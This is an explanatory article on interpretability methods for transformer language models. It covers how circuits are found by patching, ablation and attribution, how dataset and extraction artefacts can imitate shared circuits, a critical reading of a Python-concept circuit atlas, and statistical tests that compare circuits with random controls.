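# How to tell shared circuits from dataset artefacts in transformer language models

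## What a circuit is and what would make one an artefact

Mechanistic interpretability tries to work out how a trained neural network computes its outputs. In language models, its main object of study is the circuit, a subset of the model's components, or of the connections between them, that researchers claim carries out one particular behaviour, such as making a verb agree with its subject. Researchers often find the same components across many related prompts and report a shared circuit. This recurrence may be evidence of a common mechanism, but it may also come from something the prompts happened to have in common, or from the procedure that selected the components. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what the selection procedures do.

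### The transformer as a graph

A transformer language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. It turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which holds several attention heads and one MLP block, a small feed-forward network. An attention head moves information from one token's position to another's. An MLP block works on each position separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the link between these parts as a communication channel, the residual stream: every component reads from the stream, computes something and adds its result back in. Nothing ever overwrites the stream, so a later component can remove an earlier contribution only by adding its negative. Rai, Zhou and colleagues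 (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the update for one layer as

h(i, l) = h(i, l − 1) + a(i, l) + f(i, l)

where h(i, l) is the vector for token i after layer l, a is the combined output of that layer's attention heads, and f is the output of its MLP block.

Each head adds its own output, so a researcher can study or remove one head without touching its neighbours. These contributions persist, so a head in layer 2 can affect an MLP block in layer 9 directly, without the layers in between having to pass the information on. The model can therefore be represented as a graph whose nodes are the attention heads and MLP blocks, with an edge wherever one component's output enters a later component's input. Such a graph has few nodes but many edges. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) counts 234 nodes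 in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports 32,491 edges even in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model on which much circuit research relies.

A circuit is a small part of this graph. The induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences, needs only two attention heads and the connection between them. Suppose a text contains the name "Dursley", which the model splits into "D", "urs" and "ley", and later another "D". One head has already recorded, at the position of "urs", that the previous token was "D". A head in a later layer uses this record to raise the probability of "urs" as the next token. Researchers can also use a finer graph, with individual MLP neurons as nodes, or with features, which are patterns of activation that a second network has learned to pick out.

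### Activation patching and ablation

Activation patching is the basic tool for finding out which nodes matter. Subject–verb agreement, one of the tasks Hanna and colleagues use, illustrates it well. The clean prompt is "The keys on the cabinet", which the model should continue with "are". The corrupted prompt is "The key on the cabinet", which it should continue with "is". The metric is the probability of "are" minus the probability of "is". *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure with three runs. The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt and saves every activation, does the same with the corrupted prompt, and then reruns one of the prompts while replacing a chosen component's activation with its value from the other run. To use invented numbers, the metric might be 0.8 on the clean prompt and −0.6 on the corrupted one. If putting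 one head's corrupted output into the clean run lowers the metric to 0.1, that head carries much of the information about grammatical number. If doing the same with another head leaves the metric at 0.79, that head hardly matters for this task.

Which components activation patching finds depends on the direction of the swap. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes noising from denoising. Noising puts corrupted activations into a clean run to test whether a component is necessary to maintain the behaviour. Denoising puts clean activations into a corrupted run to test whether a component is sufficient to restore it. Suppose component C gives the right output only when A and B both supply correct input. Noising any one of the three breaks the behaviour, so noising finds them all. Denoising finds only C, because restoring A or B alone leaves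 the other corrupted. If either A or B is enough by itself, denoising finds all three, while noising misses A and B. Denoising a late component can also restore the behaviour by itself, because its saved activation already includes the results of earlier computation.

Patching traces only what differs between the two prompts. A component that detects that a verb comes next behaves the same after "keys" and "key", so patching misses it, even if it is important for producing a verb. For this reason, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) argue in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that the corrupted input largely defines the task.

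Ablation removes a component's contribution to test how much the model's performance depends on it. Zero ablation sets the head's output to zero. This is simple but arbitrary, because zero is not a special value for the model, and it can push later layers into states that don't occur in normal use. Mean ablation substitutes the head's average output over a dataset. In the example, this would preserve whatever is common to all such sentences and blur the difference between singular and plural. Resample ablation substitutes the head's output on another input, here "The key on the cabinet", which is the same operation as noising.

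These interventions supply the standard tests of a whole circuit. A circuit is necessary if ablating it destroys the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when the researcher keeps the circuit and ablates the rest. Faithfulness puts a number on the latter. Hanna and colleagues feed the model the clean prompt, replace the activation on every edge outside the circuit with its corrupted value, and measure the result m. With b for the full model's score on clean inputs and b′ for its score on corrupted ones, the normalised faithfulness is

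(m − b′) / (b − b′)

With the invented numbers above, a circuit that scores 0.66 has a faithfulness of 1.26 / 1.4, or 0.9. A value of 1 means the circuit matches the full model. Values above 1 are possible because some components make the right answer less likely, and a circuit without them can score higher than the full model. Mueller and colleagues point out that researchers have used "faithfulness" for two different goals, finding the components that help performance and finding all the components that affect it, whether they help or hurt. They propose a separate measure for each goal.

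### How automated methods choose the edges

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that automates the slow work of manual patching. ACDC starts from the full graph and works backwards from the output. At each component, it goes through the incoming edges one at a time and replaces each edge's activation with the one from the corrupted prompt. It then measures how far the model's predictions have moved from those of the intact model, using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If the replacement raises the divergence by less than a threshold τ, ACDC removes the edge permanently; otherwise it restores the edge. On a task where GPT-2 small has to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of roughly 32,000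 edges, all of which earlier manual work had also found. But each decision depends on which edges have already been removed, and in one case Conmy and colleagues found that the order of visiting edges changed the result. They also found that circuit recovery was very sensitive to the choice of corrupted prompts.

ACDC has to test the edges one by one, which becomes expensive in large models. Edge attribution patching (EAP) instead estimates all the effects together from gradients. For an edge from component u to component v, the score is

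(z′ − z) · ∇L

where z and z′ are the outputs of u on the clean and the corrupted prompt, and ∇L is the rate at which the loss (the metric with its sign reversed) changes with the input to v. The estimate fails where the loss happens to be flat at the clean prompt although a real swap would change it a good deal. Hanna and colleagues therefore average the gradient over several points, five in practice, on the straight line between the embeddings of the two prompts. This is EAP with integrated gradients, or EAP-IG. The researcher then keeps the highest-scoring edges, or in a version that scores nodes, the top K% of components. In the comparison by Mueller and colleagues, attribution methods of this kind did best at locating circuits, together with methods that learn which parts of the graph to mask.

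A top-K% rule returns a circuit of the chosen size for any set of prompts, including prompts with no behaviour in common. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore use "circuit" as an operational term for a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the model's performance. They accept that the subgraph found depends on how one draws the graph, selects the edges and measures faithfulness.

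### What "shared" can mean, and how to measure it

A circuit for Python's import statement, which loads a module of existing code, may recur in three ways. It may recur across inputs, if the same components matter for `import os` and `import numpy`; this is the ordinary sense of a shared circuit. It may recur across tasks, if those components also matter for `break` statements or for adding two numbers. Or it may recur across models, if separately trained networks develop matching circuits, as the universality hypothesis predicts. Evidence for one kind of recurrence does not carry over to the others, and the terms for them are easy to confuse. Rai and colleagues use "universality" both for recurrence across models and for recurrence across tasks. *CSP-Atlas* (Wilam, 2026), a study of a small sparse model trained on Python code, uses "universal circuit" for the units in that model that stay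 active across all contexts of a construct.

The common measure of recurrence is Jaccard overlap, the number of components that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. It is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for disjoint ones. Values in between have to be compared with the overlap expected by chance. If two random sets each contain a fraction p of N components, on average they share p²N and together cover 2pN − p²N, so the expected overlap is close to p / (2 − p). This is about 0.05 when each set contains 10% of the components, and about 0.18 when each contains 30%.

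This calculation assumes that every component is equally likely to be selected, which can be far from true of real methods. Li and Subramani found that MLP blocks made up 93.5% and 98.5% of their EAP-IG circuits in two versions of Gemma 2 2B. The model has only 26 MLP blocks, and a top-10% circuit contains about 24 components. Any two circuits of 24 MLP blocks must have at least 22 in common, so their overlap, measured as a share of their combined components, is at least 22/26, or 85%, whatever the tasks. Li and Subramani report overlaps of 83% and 88% between circuits for different tasks in these two models, which is close to this minimum. A fair chance level therefore has to be calculated from random sets with the same mix of component types.

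Overlap is also weak evidence about function. Hanna and colleagues found that EAP and EAP-IG circuits both had high node overlap with reference circuits from causal interventions, but the EAP-IG circuits were more faithful. Circuit size also affects the overlap score, so a circuit contained entirely in another twice its size scores only 0.5.

### Four rival explanations of recurrence

Programming languages are useful here because a grammar settles which constructs a text contains. Python's parser turns a program into a tree of typed nodes, the abstract syntax tree. The line `import os` produces an Import node, but `msg = "import duties"` does not. Suppose a researcher extracts a circuit for each of several hundred import statements and finds thirty components in nearly all of them. The model may have a mechanism for imports, but there are at least four other explanations, and more than one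 may hold at once. An apparent circuit is a dataset artefact if the choice of prompts produced it, and an extraction artefact if the discovery method did.

The thirty components may be responding to the word `import`, which every import statement contains, rather than to import statements themselves. Wilam states this confound and tests for it with checker prompts. These are valid Python in which the keyword appears inside a string, a comment, a longer identifier, a dictionary key or a printed message, but the parser finds no Import node. Components that stay active on these prompts respond at least partly to the word. Those that become inactive may track import statements, but a component that merely detects `import` at the start of a line would also be inactive. A docstring (a block of explanatory text in the code) with a line that begins "import" could reveal such a component, but Wilam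 lists docstrings among the contexts that the checker prompts leave out. Wilam also recorded activations without ablating anything, so even a component that tracks import statements may contribute nothing to how the model handles them.

Prompts can share more than a keyword. Programmers usually put imports together at the top of a file, and generating the examples from a single template makes them even more uniform. The thirty components might then track "first lines of a file". Li and Subramani found a clear case of this in English, in the indirect object identification (IOI) task, where the model must complete a sentence such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave the milk to" with "Mary". They split the activations of Gemma 2 2B into features. Ablating the 256 features that recurred in at least half of the prompts left accuracy at 100%, but ablating each prompt's own top 10% of features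 lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20 nats, a fall in probability by a factor of at least 160,000. They conclude that the recurring features encode the template and that the features that select the name vary from prompt to prompt.

The choice of words can have a similar effect even when the template stays fixed. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran a copying task with tokens from different frequency bands of the training data. The resulting circuits differed in structure and were larger for rare tokens, but the edges found in only one band's circuit were also useful on the other bands. Prompts that import `os` and `numpy` might likewise give a different "import circuit" from prompts that import obscure packages, even if the model handles both the same way.

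Components may also recur because of the extraction method. Li and Subramani extracted circuits with EAP-IG and with relevance patching, a related technique that uses a modified gradient. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. Changing the method thus altered the circuit more than changing the task did. If thirty components recur over import statements under EAP-IG, they may be components that EAP-IG ranks highly on almost any prompt. Random variation causes the opposite error by making a shared circuit look like different ones. When Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated an extraction within one frequency band, they got structurally different circuits that did the same work. A difference between the circuits for `import os` and `from os import path` therefore means little unless it exceeds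 the difference between two extractions for `import os`.

Finally, the thirty components may be stable and indispensable without being specific to imports. Li and Subramani compared the EAP-IG circuits for six tasks in Llama-3.2-3B, a small Meta model, with tasks as different as two-digit addition and school science questions. All six circuits contained the same 17 components. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads, one of which directed 7.9 times as much attention to the marker at the beginning of the text as to the body of the prompt. An "import circuit" made of such components would pass a test of necessity, because ablating them would ruin the prediction of import statements, but it would also ruin addition. The components do contribute to the model's predictions, and Li and Subramani suggest that they deserve study for their own sake, but it would be a mistake to call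 them an import circuit. Detecting that mistake requires a second task, and the choice of task matters, because components that serve all Python code would look specific to imports when compared with English prose but not when compared with `break` or `pass`.

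## Units that stay active across every prompt in a family

A researcher can look for a shared circuit without intervening on the model by running it on many prompts of one kind, recording which units become active, and keeping those that are active every time. CSP-Atlas, a May 2026 preprint by Wilam, does this for 106 Python concepts. This observational evidence shows which units are active when a construct is present, so its value depends on what else appears with the construct in the prompts. An earlier attempt to interpret single neurons showed that such evidence can be misleading.

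### A BERT neuron with three meanings

BERT is a language model from 2018 that turns a sentence into a vector of 768 numbers. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) asked whether single neurons in its final layer represent recognisable concepts. They fed the model 624,712 sentences from four datasets, sorted each dataset by how strongly its sentences activated a given neuron, and read the top ten. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of particular songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia opened with a date and reported an event, while those from a collection of novels described characters taking documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of bags and pockets.

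Each of these patterns was real within its own dataset. Two annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set had been chosen using a neuron or at random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the neuron sets, against 14% of the sets chosen at random. But the average neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets. Sets chosen using random directions in the activation space, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons, also had patterns as often as the neuron sets did, at 82%.

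Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the datasets, partly to the geometry of BERT's vectors, and partly to the annotators' readiness to see patterns. Each dataset occupies its own region of the vector space, so a linear classifier can tell which dataset a sentence came from. Neighbouring sentences within a region resemble one another, so the ten most extreme sentences in almost any direction tend to have something in common. Some directions did keep their meaning across datasets. For each pair of a neuron and a word, the researchers checked whether the word became steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose. This held for between 23% and 30% of pairs within a single dataset but for only 1.9% in all four, which is still far more than chance would produce across four datasets.

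Their advice was to test every interpretation on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) partly follows this advice in studying neurons that promote one particular next token. Each neuron's top prompts come from at least two subsets of a large mixed corpus, but according to the paper, the illusion could still occur for a neuron whose activation peaks in only one kind of text. A milder form of the problem appears even in models built to be easy to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to zero. Only some nodes in their circuits kept a single meaning across all the training data.

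### From 63,800 prompts to 106 circuits

The model in CSP-Atlas is one of these sparse models. The model card for the released weights, OpenAI's *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025*, lists it as the model behind the paper's results on bracket counting and variable binding. It has 8 layers, and each layer's MLP block adds a vector of 2,048 numbers to the residual stream. Wilam treats each of these numbers as a unit. Gao and colleagues generally set all but the largest quarter of the values at each such point to zero, which would leave about 512 of the 2,048 units active for each token. A researcher can therefore count a unit as inactive when its value is zero, without choosing an arbitrary threshold. Dense models do require such a threshold. *What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026), a follow-up on two larger models, describes the circuits at the lowest activity threshold as "trivially full".

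The concepts are 43 Python constructs and 63 builtins. Constructs are types of node in the abstract syntax tree, such as For, Import and ListComp. Builtins are the functions, types and exceptions that Python provides without an import, such as `print`, `dict` and `ValueError`. A program generates 50 variations of a snippet for each pair of one construct and one builtin, for example a `for` loop over a `range`. Variable names come from five domains (finance, biology, gaming, physics and e-commerce). About 40% of the snippets are at the top level of the file, 30% are inside a function and 30% are inside a method. Some have unrelated code before or after them. Wilam discards snippets to which the model assigns too low a probability, which leaves 1,276 pairs, or 63,800 prompts.

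The model reads each prompt once, and Wilam records the eight MLP outputs at the last token. A unit counts as active if the absolute value of its output exceeds a threshold ε. A consistency filter then keeps the units that are active in at least C% of a pair's 50 variations. Call the resulting set M(a, b) for construct a and builtin b. The universal circuit of the construct is the intersection over builtins,

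U(a) = ⋂ M(a, b), taken over all b that occur with a,

and the universal circuit of a builtin is the corresponding intersection over constructs. The idea is that varying the builtin removes whatever depends on the builtin and leaves what belongs to the `for` loop. Wilam repeats the extraction with ε at 0.001, 0.1 and 0.5 and with C at 20%, 50% and 80%, which makes nine settings.

Checker prompts supply the contrast. They exist for the 58 concepts whose keyword can occur without the concept: 24 constructs and 34 builtins. Each concept gets about 50 of them, in five categories such as comments and dictionary keys. If A is the universal circuit in one layer and B the set of units active on the checker prompts, the units fall into three groups:

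- concept-only, A \ B: active with the construct but not with the bare keyword
- shared, A ∩ B: active with both
- token-only, B \ A: active with the keyword but not in the universal circuit

The concept fraction is the size of A \ B divided by the size of A.

Wilam presents the 1,276 pairs as the full product of 43 constructs and 63 builtins, but 43 × 63 is 2,709. The dataset's card on Hugging Face also lists 1,276 pairs, with no explanation for the missing 1,433. Perhaps the generator could not build a sensible snippet for some combinations, or too few snippets passed the probability filter. On average, a construct occurs with about 30 builtins and a builtin with about 20 constructs. The intersections therefore cover far fewer contexts than the paper's "all 63 builtins" and "all 43 AST nodes", which makes it easier for a unit to be active in every one.

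### What the circuits look like

The concept fraction depends heavily on the layer and the kind of concept. Wilam separates the 24 testable constructs into six "modular" ones, which are single statements without a nested body (`import`, `from … import`, `break`, `continue`, `pass` and `assert`), and 18 others, such as `for`, `if` and `return`. At ε = 0.001 and C = 80%, the concept fractions in per cent are:

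| Layer | Modular constructs | Other constructs | Builtins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.1 | 4.7 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 4.9 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 23.1 | 6.3 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 26.9 | 8.4 | 4.9 |
| 5 | 30.4 | 9.0 | 3.0 |
| 6 | 23.4 | 9.7 | 4.4 |
| 7 | 17.6 | 6.1 | 2.6 |

In layer 1, almost every unit that is active on a construct is also active on its bare keyword. This overlap falls in the middle layers for modular constructs but hardly falls in any layer for builtins. Even where the overlap is lowest, about 70% of a modular construct's circuit is also active on the checker prompts.

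The abstract gives a larger number, that concept-only units make up as much as 62.5% of the "loudest-firing" ones. It comes from layer 5 at ε = 0.5 and C = 80%, and at that threshold hardly any units remain:

| Group | Concept-only | Shared | Circuit size | Concept fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 modular constructs | 10 | 6 | 16 | 62.5% |
| 18 other constructs | 32 | 23 | 55 | 58.2% |
| 34 builtins | 0 | 36 | 36 | 0.0% |

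The 62.5% is 10 units out of 16, summed over six constructs. The average circuit in this group has fewer than three units, and moving one unit from one column to the other would change the percentage by more than six points. A unit that belongs to several circuits presumably counts once for each, so the 10 may include duplicates. Layer 5 is also exceptional, since the average concept fraction of the 24 constructs over all layers is 9.8% at the same setting.

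The sweep shows that the ordering of the groups doesn't depend on one choice of threshold. Constructs have a higher mean concept fraction than builtins at every setting, from 1.6% against 0.4% at the most permissive to 9.8% against 0.3% at the strictest. The ratio runs from just under 3 to more than 30, although the paper's appendix gives it as 4 to 9. The nine settings amount to only about five distinct measurements, because changing C moves the averages by at most 0.2 points once ε is 0.1 or higher. All of them also use the same prompts, and a unit that responds strongly to some accident of the prompts will pass a high threshold as easily as one that responds to the construct.

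Wilam draws two further conclusions, and both need caution. One is that the model organises constructs by computational structure, because the six modular constructs cluster together even though `break` and `import` are unrelated in meaning. The clustering compares the constructs' concept-only units by Jaccard overlap. When the tree of similarities is cut into four groups, the six constructs form a single group in layer 3. In later layers, including layer 5, they remain closer to one another than to other concepts but spread over at least two of the four groups.

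The other is a ranking of all concepts by how far the model represents them as structure. At the top are 19 constructs that have no keyword, such as assignments and comparisons. Wilam placed them there without testing them, on the assumption that the token confound cannot arise without a keyword. But the symbol `=` could cause the same confound, since every assignment contains it and it also appears in `f(x=1)`, which is not an assignment. Checker prompts for such symbols would be easy to write.

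### Does a non-empty intersection show a circuit?

Each of the 106 universal circuits contains at least one unit at all nine settings. Wilam takes this as evidence that the model has dedicated circuitry for every concept tested, arguing that random binary vectors of the same density would have no active unit in common. Wilam repeats the argument in the follow-up on larger models.

Its strength is easy to calculate. Suppose each of the 2,048 units is active in any one context with probability q, independently of the other contexts. The expected number that survive K contexts is 2,048 × q^K. For the 63 contexts that the paper describes, and for the 30 and 20 that the number of pairs implies, this gives:

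| Activity in each context | 20 contexts | 30 contexts | 63 contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.002 | 0.000002 | practically 0 |
| 90% | 249 | 87 | 2.7 |
| 99% | 1,675 | 1,515 | 1,087 |
| 100% | 2,048 | 2,048 | 2,048 |

Wilam has in mind units that are active half the time, and none of these are active in every context. Of the units that are active 90% of the time, about three are active in all of 63 contexts, and many more are active in all of 30. Units that are always active remain no matter how many contexts are compared or what the prompts are about.

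Real networks contain a mix of these kinds of unit, which an average density hides. Suppose a layer has 2,048 units, of which 512 are active on each prompt, a density of 25%. Suppose also that 40 units are active on every prompt and the other 2,008 share the remaining 472 places at random, so that each is active 23.5% of the time. Random vectors with a density of 25% would leave an empty intersection after 30 contexts, but this layer would leave the same 40 units whether the prompts were for `import`, for `print`, or chosen at random. A larger intersection than random vectors produce therefore shows only that units differ in how often they are active, or that their activity is correlated across contexts, which is expected in a trained network.

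The consistency filter weakens the argument further at its most permissive setting, C = 20%, where a unit needs to be active on only 10 of a pair's 50 prompts. If every unit were active on a random 25% of prompts, this would happen with a probability of about 84%, so each set M(a, b) would contain most of the layer. About 57 units would be left after 20 contexts and about ten after 30, so every concept would have a "universal circuit" made of noise. At C = 50% or 80% this effect disappears, and permanently active units become the main worry.

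The counts from layer 5 suggest that such a unit exists. The shared column lists 6 for six constructs, 23 for 18 constructs and 36 for 34 builtins. If one unit exceeded 0.5 on nearly every prompt, it would add one shared member to each circuit and produce 6, 18 and 34, leaving only seven entries to explain. This is an inference from totals, but it could be checked against the released masks, which record the units of every circuit. If it is right, the builtin circuits in this layer consist almost entirely of a single unit that has nothing to do with builtins. Wilam's description of them as "token-driven" would then be wrong, because a unit that is active on nearly every prompt isn't responding to the word `print`.

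### Shuffling the labels

A better comparison keeps the recorded activity and breaks only its connection to the concepts. To test the Import circuit this way, we would go through the roughly 30 builtins that occur with Import and, for each builtin b, replace the set M(Import, b) with M(a, b), where a is a randomly chosen construct that also occurs with b. The sets would then come from a mix of constructs, such as a `while` loop over `range` and an `assert` about `dict`. We would intersect these sets and record how many units survive and which ones, then repeat the process a thousand times with new random choices.

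The shuffled sets match the real ones in overall density, how often each unit is active, which units tend to be active together, the number of contexts, and the effect of the consistency filter. Random vectors match only the density. A unit that is always active appears in every shuffled intersection as well as the real one, so it no longer counts as evidence for Import. A unit active in 95% of all the sets appears in about one shuffled intersection in five. A unit active on all import statements and little else appears in the real intersection and in almost none of the shuffled ones. If the real Import circuit has three units and the shuffled ones typically have one, about two units need an explanation that involves imports.

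According to the Hugging Face card, Wilam does use a permutation test elsewhere, to count the layers in which a concept's circuit resembles its nearest neighbours more than expected by chance. `Break` ranks first, with three significant layers out of eight. No such test supports the claim that the circuits exist at all, although the released files contain the pair-by-pair masks needed to run one.

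Passing a shuffled-label test would show that activity on import snippets shares something that activity on mixed snippets lacks, but it would not identify what is shared. Every import snippet contains the word `import`. Shuffling the labels produces groups that no longer share this word or anything else specific to import snippets, so a unit that detects the word would pass the test.

### What checker prompts repair, and how prompts end

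Checker prompts control for the keyword and also filter out most of the permanently active units. A unit that is active on every prompt is also active on the checker prompts, so it counts as shared rather than concept-only. The concept-only counts are therefore much better evidence than the non-empty intersections. Units that are always active could not produce the difference between `import` at 30% and `print` near zero.

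The shared group is still ambiguous because it includes both units that respond to the keyword and units that respond to any Python code. Separating them requires a third set of prompts that contain neither the keyword nor the construct. A unit that is also active on those prompts is not specific to `break`, either as a keyword or as a construct. Adding them would take little work, since most of the snippets for other constructs can be reused.

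The consistency filter can also inflate the concept-only group. Wilam applies the same C to the checker prompts as to the concept prompts. Consider a unit that responds to the word `break` in comments, strings and printed messages but not inside `breakdown_count` or a dictionary key. If the five categories are equally common, it is active on 60% of the checker prompts. At C = 50%, it counts as active on the keyword. At C = 80%, it drops out of B, and if it also responds to real `break` statements, it becomes "concept-only", even though the word alone activates it in most places. At ε = 0.001, the mean concept fraction of constructs rises with C, from 1.6% to 3.4% to 8.3%. Some of that rise may reflect stable responses to syntax, and some may come from this effect. Comparing a circuit with each checker category separately, and removing every unit that is consistently active on any of them,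 would distinguish the two causes.

A more serious problem is that Wilam reads the activity at the last token. Attention heads can move information from the whole prompt to that position, but the MLP output there also depends strongly on the token itself. Of the five checker prompts that the paper prints for `break`, only the comment, `x = 42 # break`, ends on the keyword. The others end on a quotation mark, the number 5, a closing brace and a closing parenthesis. A snippet built around a real `break` statement may well end on `break`, unless unrelated code follows it. The concept prompts and checker prompts may therefore differ systematically in their final token, and a unit that merely tracks that token would look concept-only. Prompt length may differ as well, because all five printed examples are single lines, whereas the concept prompts can include whole functions and padding.

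The optional padding should help, since it varies the endings. Yet the filter makes almost no difference at higher thresholds, which means that units active enough to pass are active on nearly all 50 variations or on hardly any. Either these units don't depend on how a prompt ends, or the endings vary less than the design suggests. The same doubt applies to the cluster of six modular constructs. Snippets of statements without a body may end in similar ways, which would give them similar circuits for a reason largely unrelated to computational structure. Wilam lists the restriction to the last token as a limitation, but only because it may miss part of the signal, and reports no comparison of the final tokens.

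A result in the follow-up fits this worry. Wilam trained linear probes, simple classifiers that work on the model's activations, to distinguish concept prompts from checker prompts in one of the larger models. The probes reached between 97.6% and 99.7% accuracy in every layer, including the earliest. If the model had to work out the syntax step by step, we might expect accuracy to improve somewhat with depth. Information about the last token is available from the start, so a difference in how the prompts end could produce high accuracy throughout. Early layers can also pick up simple cues such as a preceding quotation mark, which could also explain the result.

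Matching the endings would remove the confound. A researcher could append the same neutral line, say `y = 0`, to every concept and checker prompt and record the activity there. Any remaining difference would have to come from earlier in the text, although the model may no longer retain information about the `break` by then. Alternatively, the researcher could record at the keyword itself and compare `break` in a statement with `break` in a comment, so that the token is identical and only the text before it differs. This suits constructs that the preceding text already identifies, such as a `break` alone on an indented line.

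Bolukbasi and colleagues' objection would still apply after any of these changes, because one generator produced all 63,800 snippets. The five sets of variable names and three levels of nesting vary the prompts within a single artificial dataset, much as the 164,246 Quora questions varied within a single dataset. A unit could be active on every generated import and on few real ones. One could test this directly with the released circuits by using the parser to find import statements in ordinary software projects and counting how many of the same units are active on them.

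## Ablation and patching tests with random controls

Ablation and patching can show whether a model uses its active units, which recording activity can't, but interpreting the results requires knowing what to expect from an ordinary circuit. Suppose that ablating the thirty components of an "import circuit" halves the model's accuracy on import statements. This supports necessity only if ablating thirty other components reduces accuracy less. Similarly, a faithfulness of 0.9 is impressive if comparable circuits score 0.05, but not if they score 0.88.

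Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) developed five such tests in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. Each test has a null hypothesis, which is a default claim that the data may contradict, and a reference distribution of the results expected if that claim is true. The p-value is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. They applied the tests to six published circuits. Two come from tiny transformers compiled from short programs with a tool called Tracr, so the true circuits are known. The induction and docstring circuits come from small attention-only transformers. The docstring task is to predict the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. The IOI circuit and the "greater-than" circuit, which completes a span of years with a later year, come from GPT-2 small.

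### Three tests against an ideal circuit

An ideal circuit would perform as well as the full model, contain everything the model uses for the task, and contain nothing else. Shi and colleagues call these properties mechanism preservation, mechanism localisation and minimality, and they derive a strict test from each.

The equivalence test checks whether a circuit preserves the full model's performance. The researcher compares their scores on each prompt and counts how often the circuit does better. The null hypothesis is that the circuit does better on between 40% and 60% of prompts. The researcher tests the count against a binomial distribution with the win rate set at the edge of that range. If the count is too far from half the prompts, the researcher rejects the null hypothesis and the circuit fails.

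The independence test checks localisation. The researcher ablates the circuit, scores the ablated model on each prompt, and measures how strongly these scores depend on the full model's scores. The null hypothesis is that the two sets of scores are independent. To get a reference distribution, the researcher shuffles the full model's scores among the prompts many times and measures the dependence after each shuffle. If the real dependence exceeds nearly all the shuffled values, the remaining components still carry information about the task, and the circuit fails the test. The test measures localisation only indirectly, so a circuit would pass even if the ablated model still solved every prompt by the same margin, because constant scores are independent of the full model's scores.

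To test whether a circuit is minimal, the researcher removes one edge and records how much the circuit's performance changes. Shi and colleagues compare this change with the effect of removing an edge assumed to be useless. They add a random path from input to output to the circuit, assuming that it contributes nothing, and then remove one of the new edges. Repeating this 1,000 or 10,000 times gives the reference distribution. The null hypothesis is that the circuit's own edge matters more than 90% of these added edges do. If the test rejects this hypothesis for any edge, the circuit fails because it contains an unnecessary edge.

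| Test | Both Tracr circuits | Induction | IOI | Greater-than | Docstring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | pass | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Independence | pass | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| Minimality | pass | pass | fail | fail | unclear |

The docstring result is unclear because the main results list a pass, but the appendix reports that fewer than half of the circuit's edges differed significantly from the added ones. The equivalence failures were large, with the IOI circuit beating the full model on 24% of prompts and the other three doing so on 3% to 10%. The minimality failures also mattered in practice, since about half of the greater-than circuit's edges and a fifth of the IOI circuit's could be removed with little effect on faithfulness.

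Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because the ideal property is the null hypothesis in all three tests. A circuit passes when there is too little evidence against it, which is more likely with less data. For example, a circuit that wins on 6 of 20 prompts passes the equivalence test, with a p-value of about 0.26, but would fail if it won on the same proportion of 200 prompts. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real flaw. The induction dataset had only 40 sequences, so the induction circuit may have passed the independence test partly because there was too little data.

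### Two tests against random circuits

The sufficiency and partial-necessity tests presume that a circuit fails unless the evidence shows otherwise. To test sufficiency, the researcher draws random circuits, measures the faithfulness of each, and counts how many are less faithful than the candidate. The null hypothesis is that the candidate is more faithful than a random circuit less than 90% of the time. Shi and colleagues drew 100 random circuits for each comparison and used a 5% significance level, so a candidate had to be more faithful than at least 96 of them to pass.

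Larger random circuits are harder to beat. The induction and docstring circuits were more faithful than random circuits with 30% of the model's edges, and the IOI and greater-than circuits beat random circuits with 90%. The 90% result is less surprising given that, if a task needs 50 particular edges, a random 90% of the model's edges includes all of them only about 0.5% of the time. Shi and colleagues use this to test whether a candidate circuit is the whole mechanism. If it is, a random circuit should match its faithfulness about as often as it contains all of the candidate's edges. The induction circuit came closer to this pattern than the docstring circuit did.

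To test partial necessity, the researcher reverses the intervention, ablating the candidate circuit and comparing the damage with that from ablating random circuits of the same size. The null hypothesis is that the candidate does more damage than a random circuit at most 90% of the time. All four circuits found in trained models passed when the random circuits were drawn from the rest of the model. The docstring circuit failed when they were drawn from the whole model and could therefore include some of the candidate's own edges.

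For IOI and greater-than, replacing the entire model's activations with corrupted ones did less damage than replacing only the circuit's. The effect disappeared under zero ablation. Corrupting only part of the model mixes activations from two prompts, which can presumably hurt task performance more than using activations from either prompt alone. Shi and colleagues conclude that damage from ablation is not enough to judge a circuit.

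### What a random control has to match

Random controls need to match the circuit's size because ablating thirty components usually does more harm than ablating ten, whichever components they are, and a larger circuit is more likely to include something useful.

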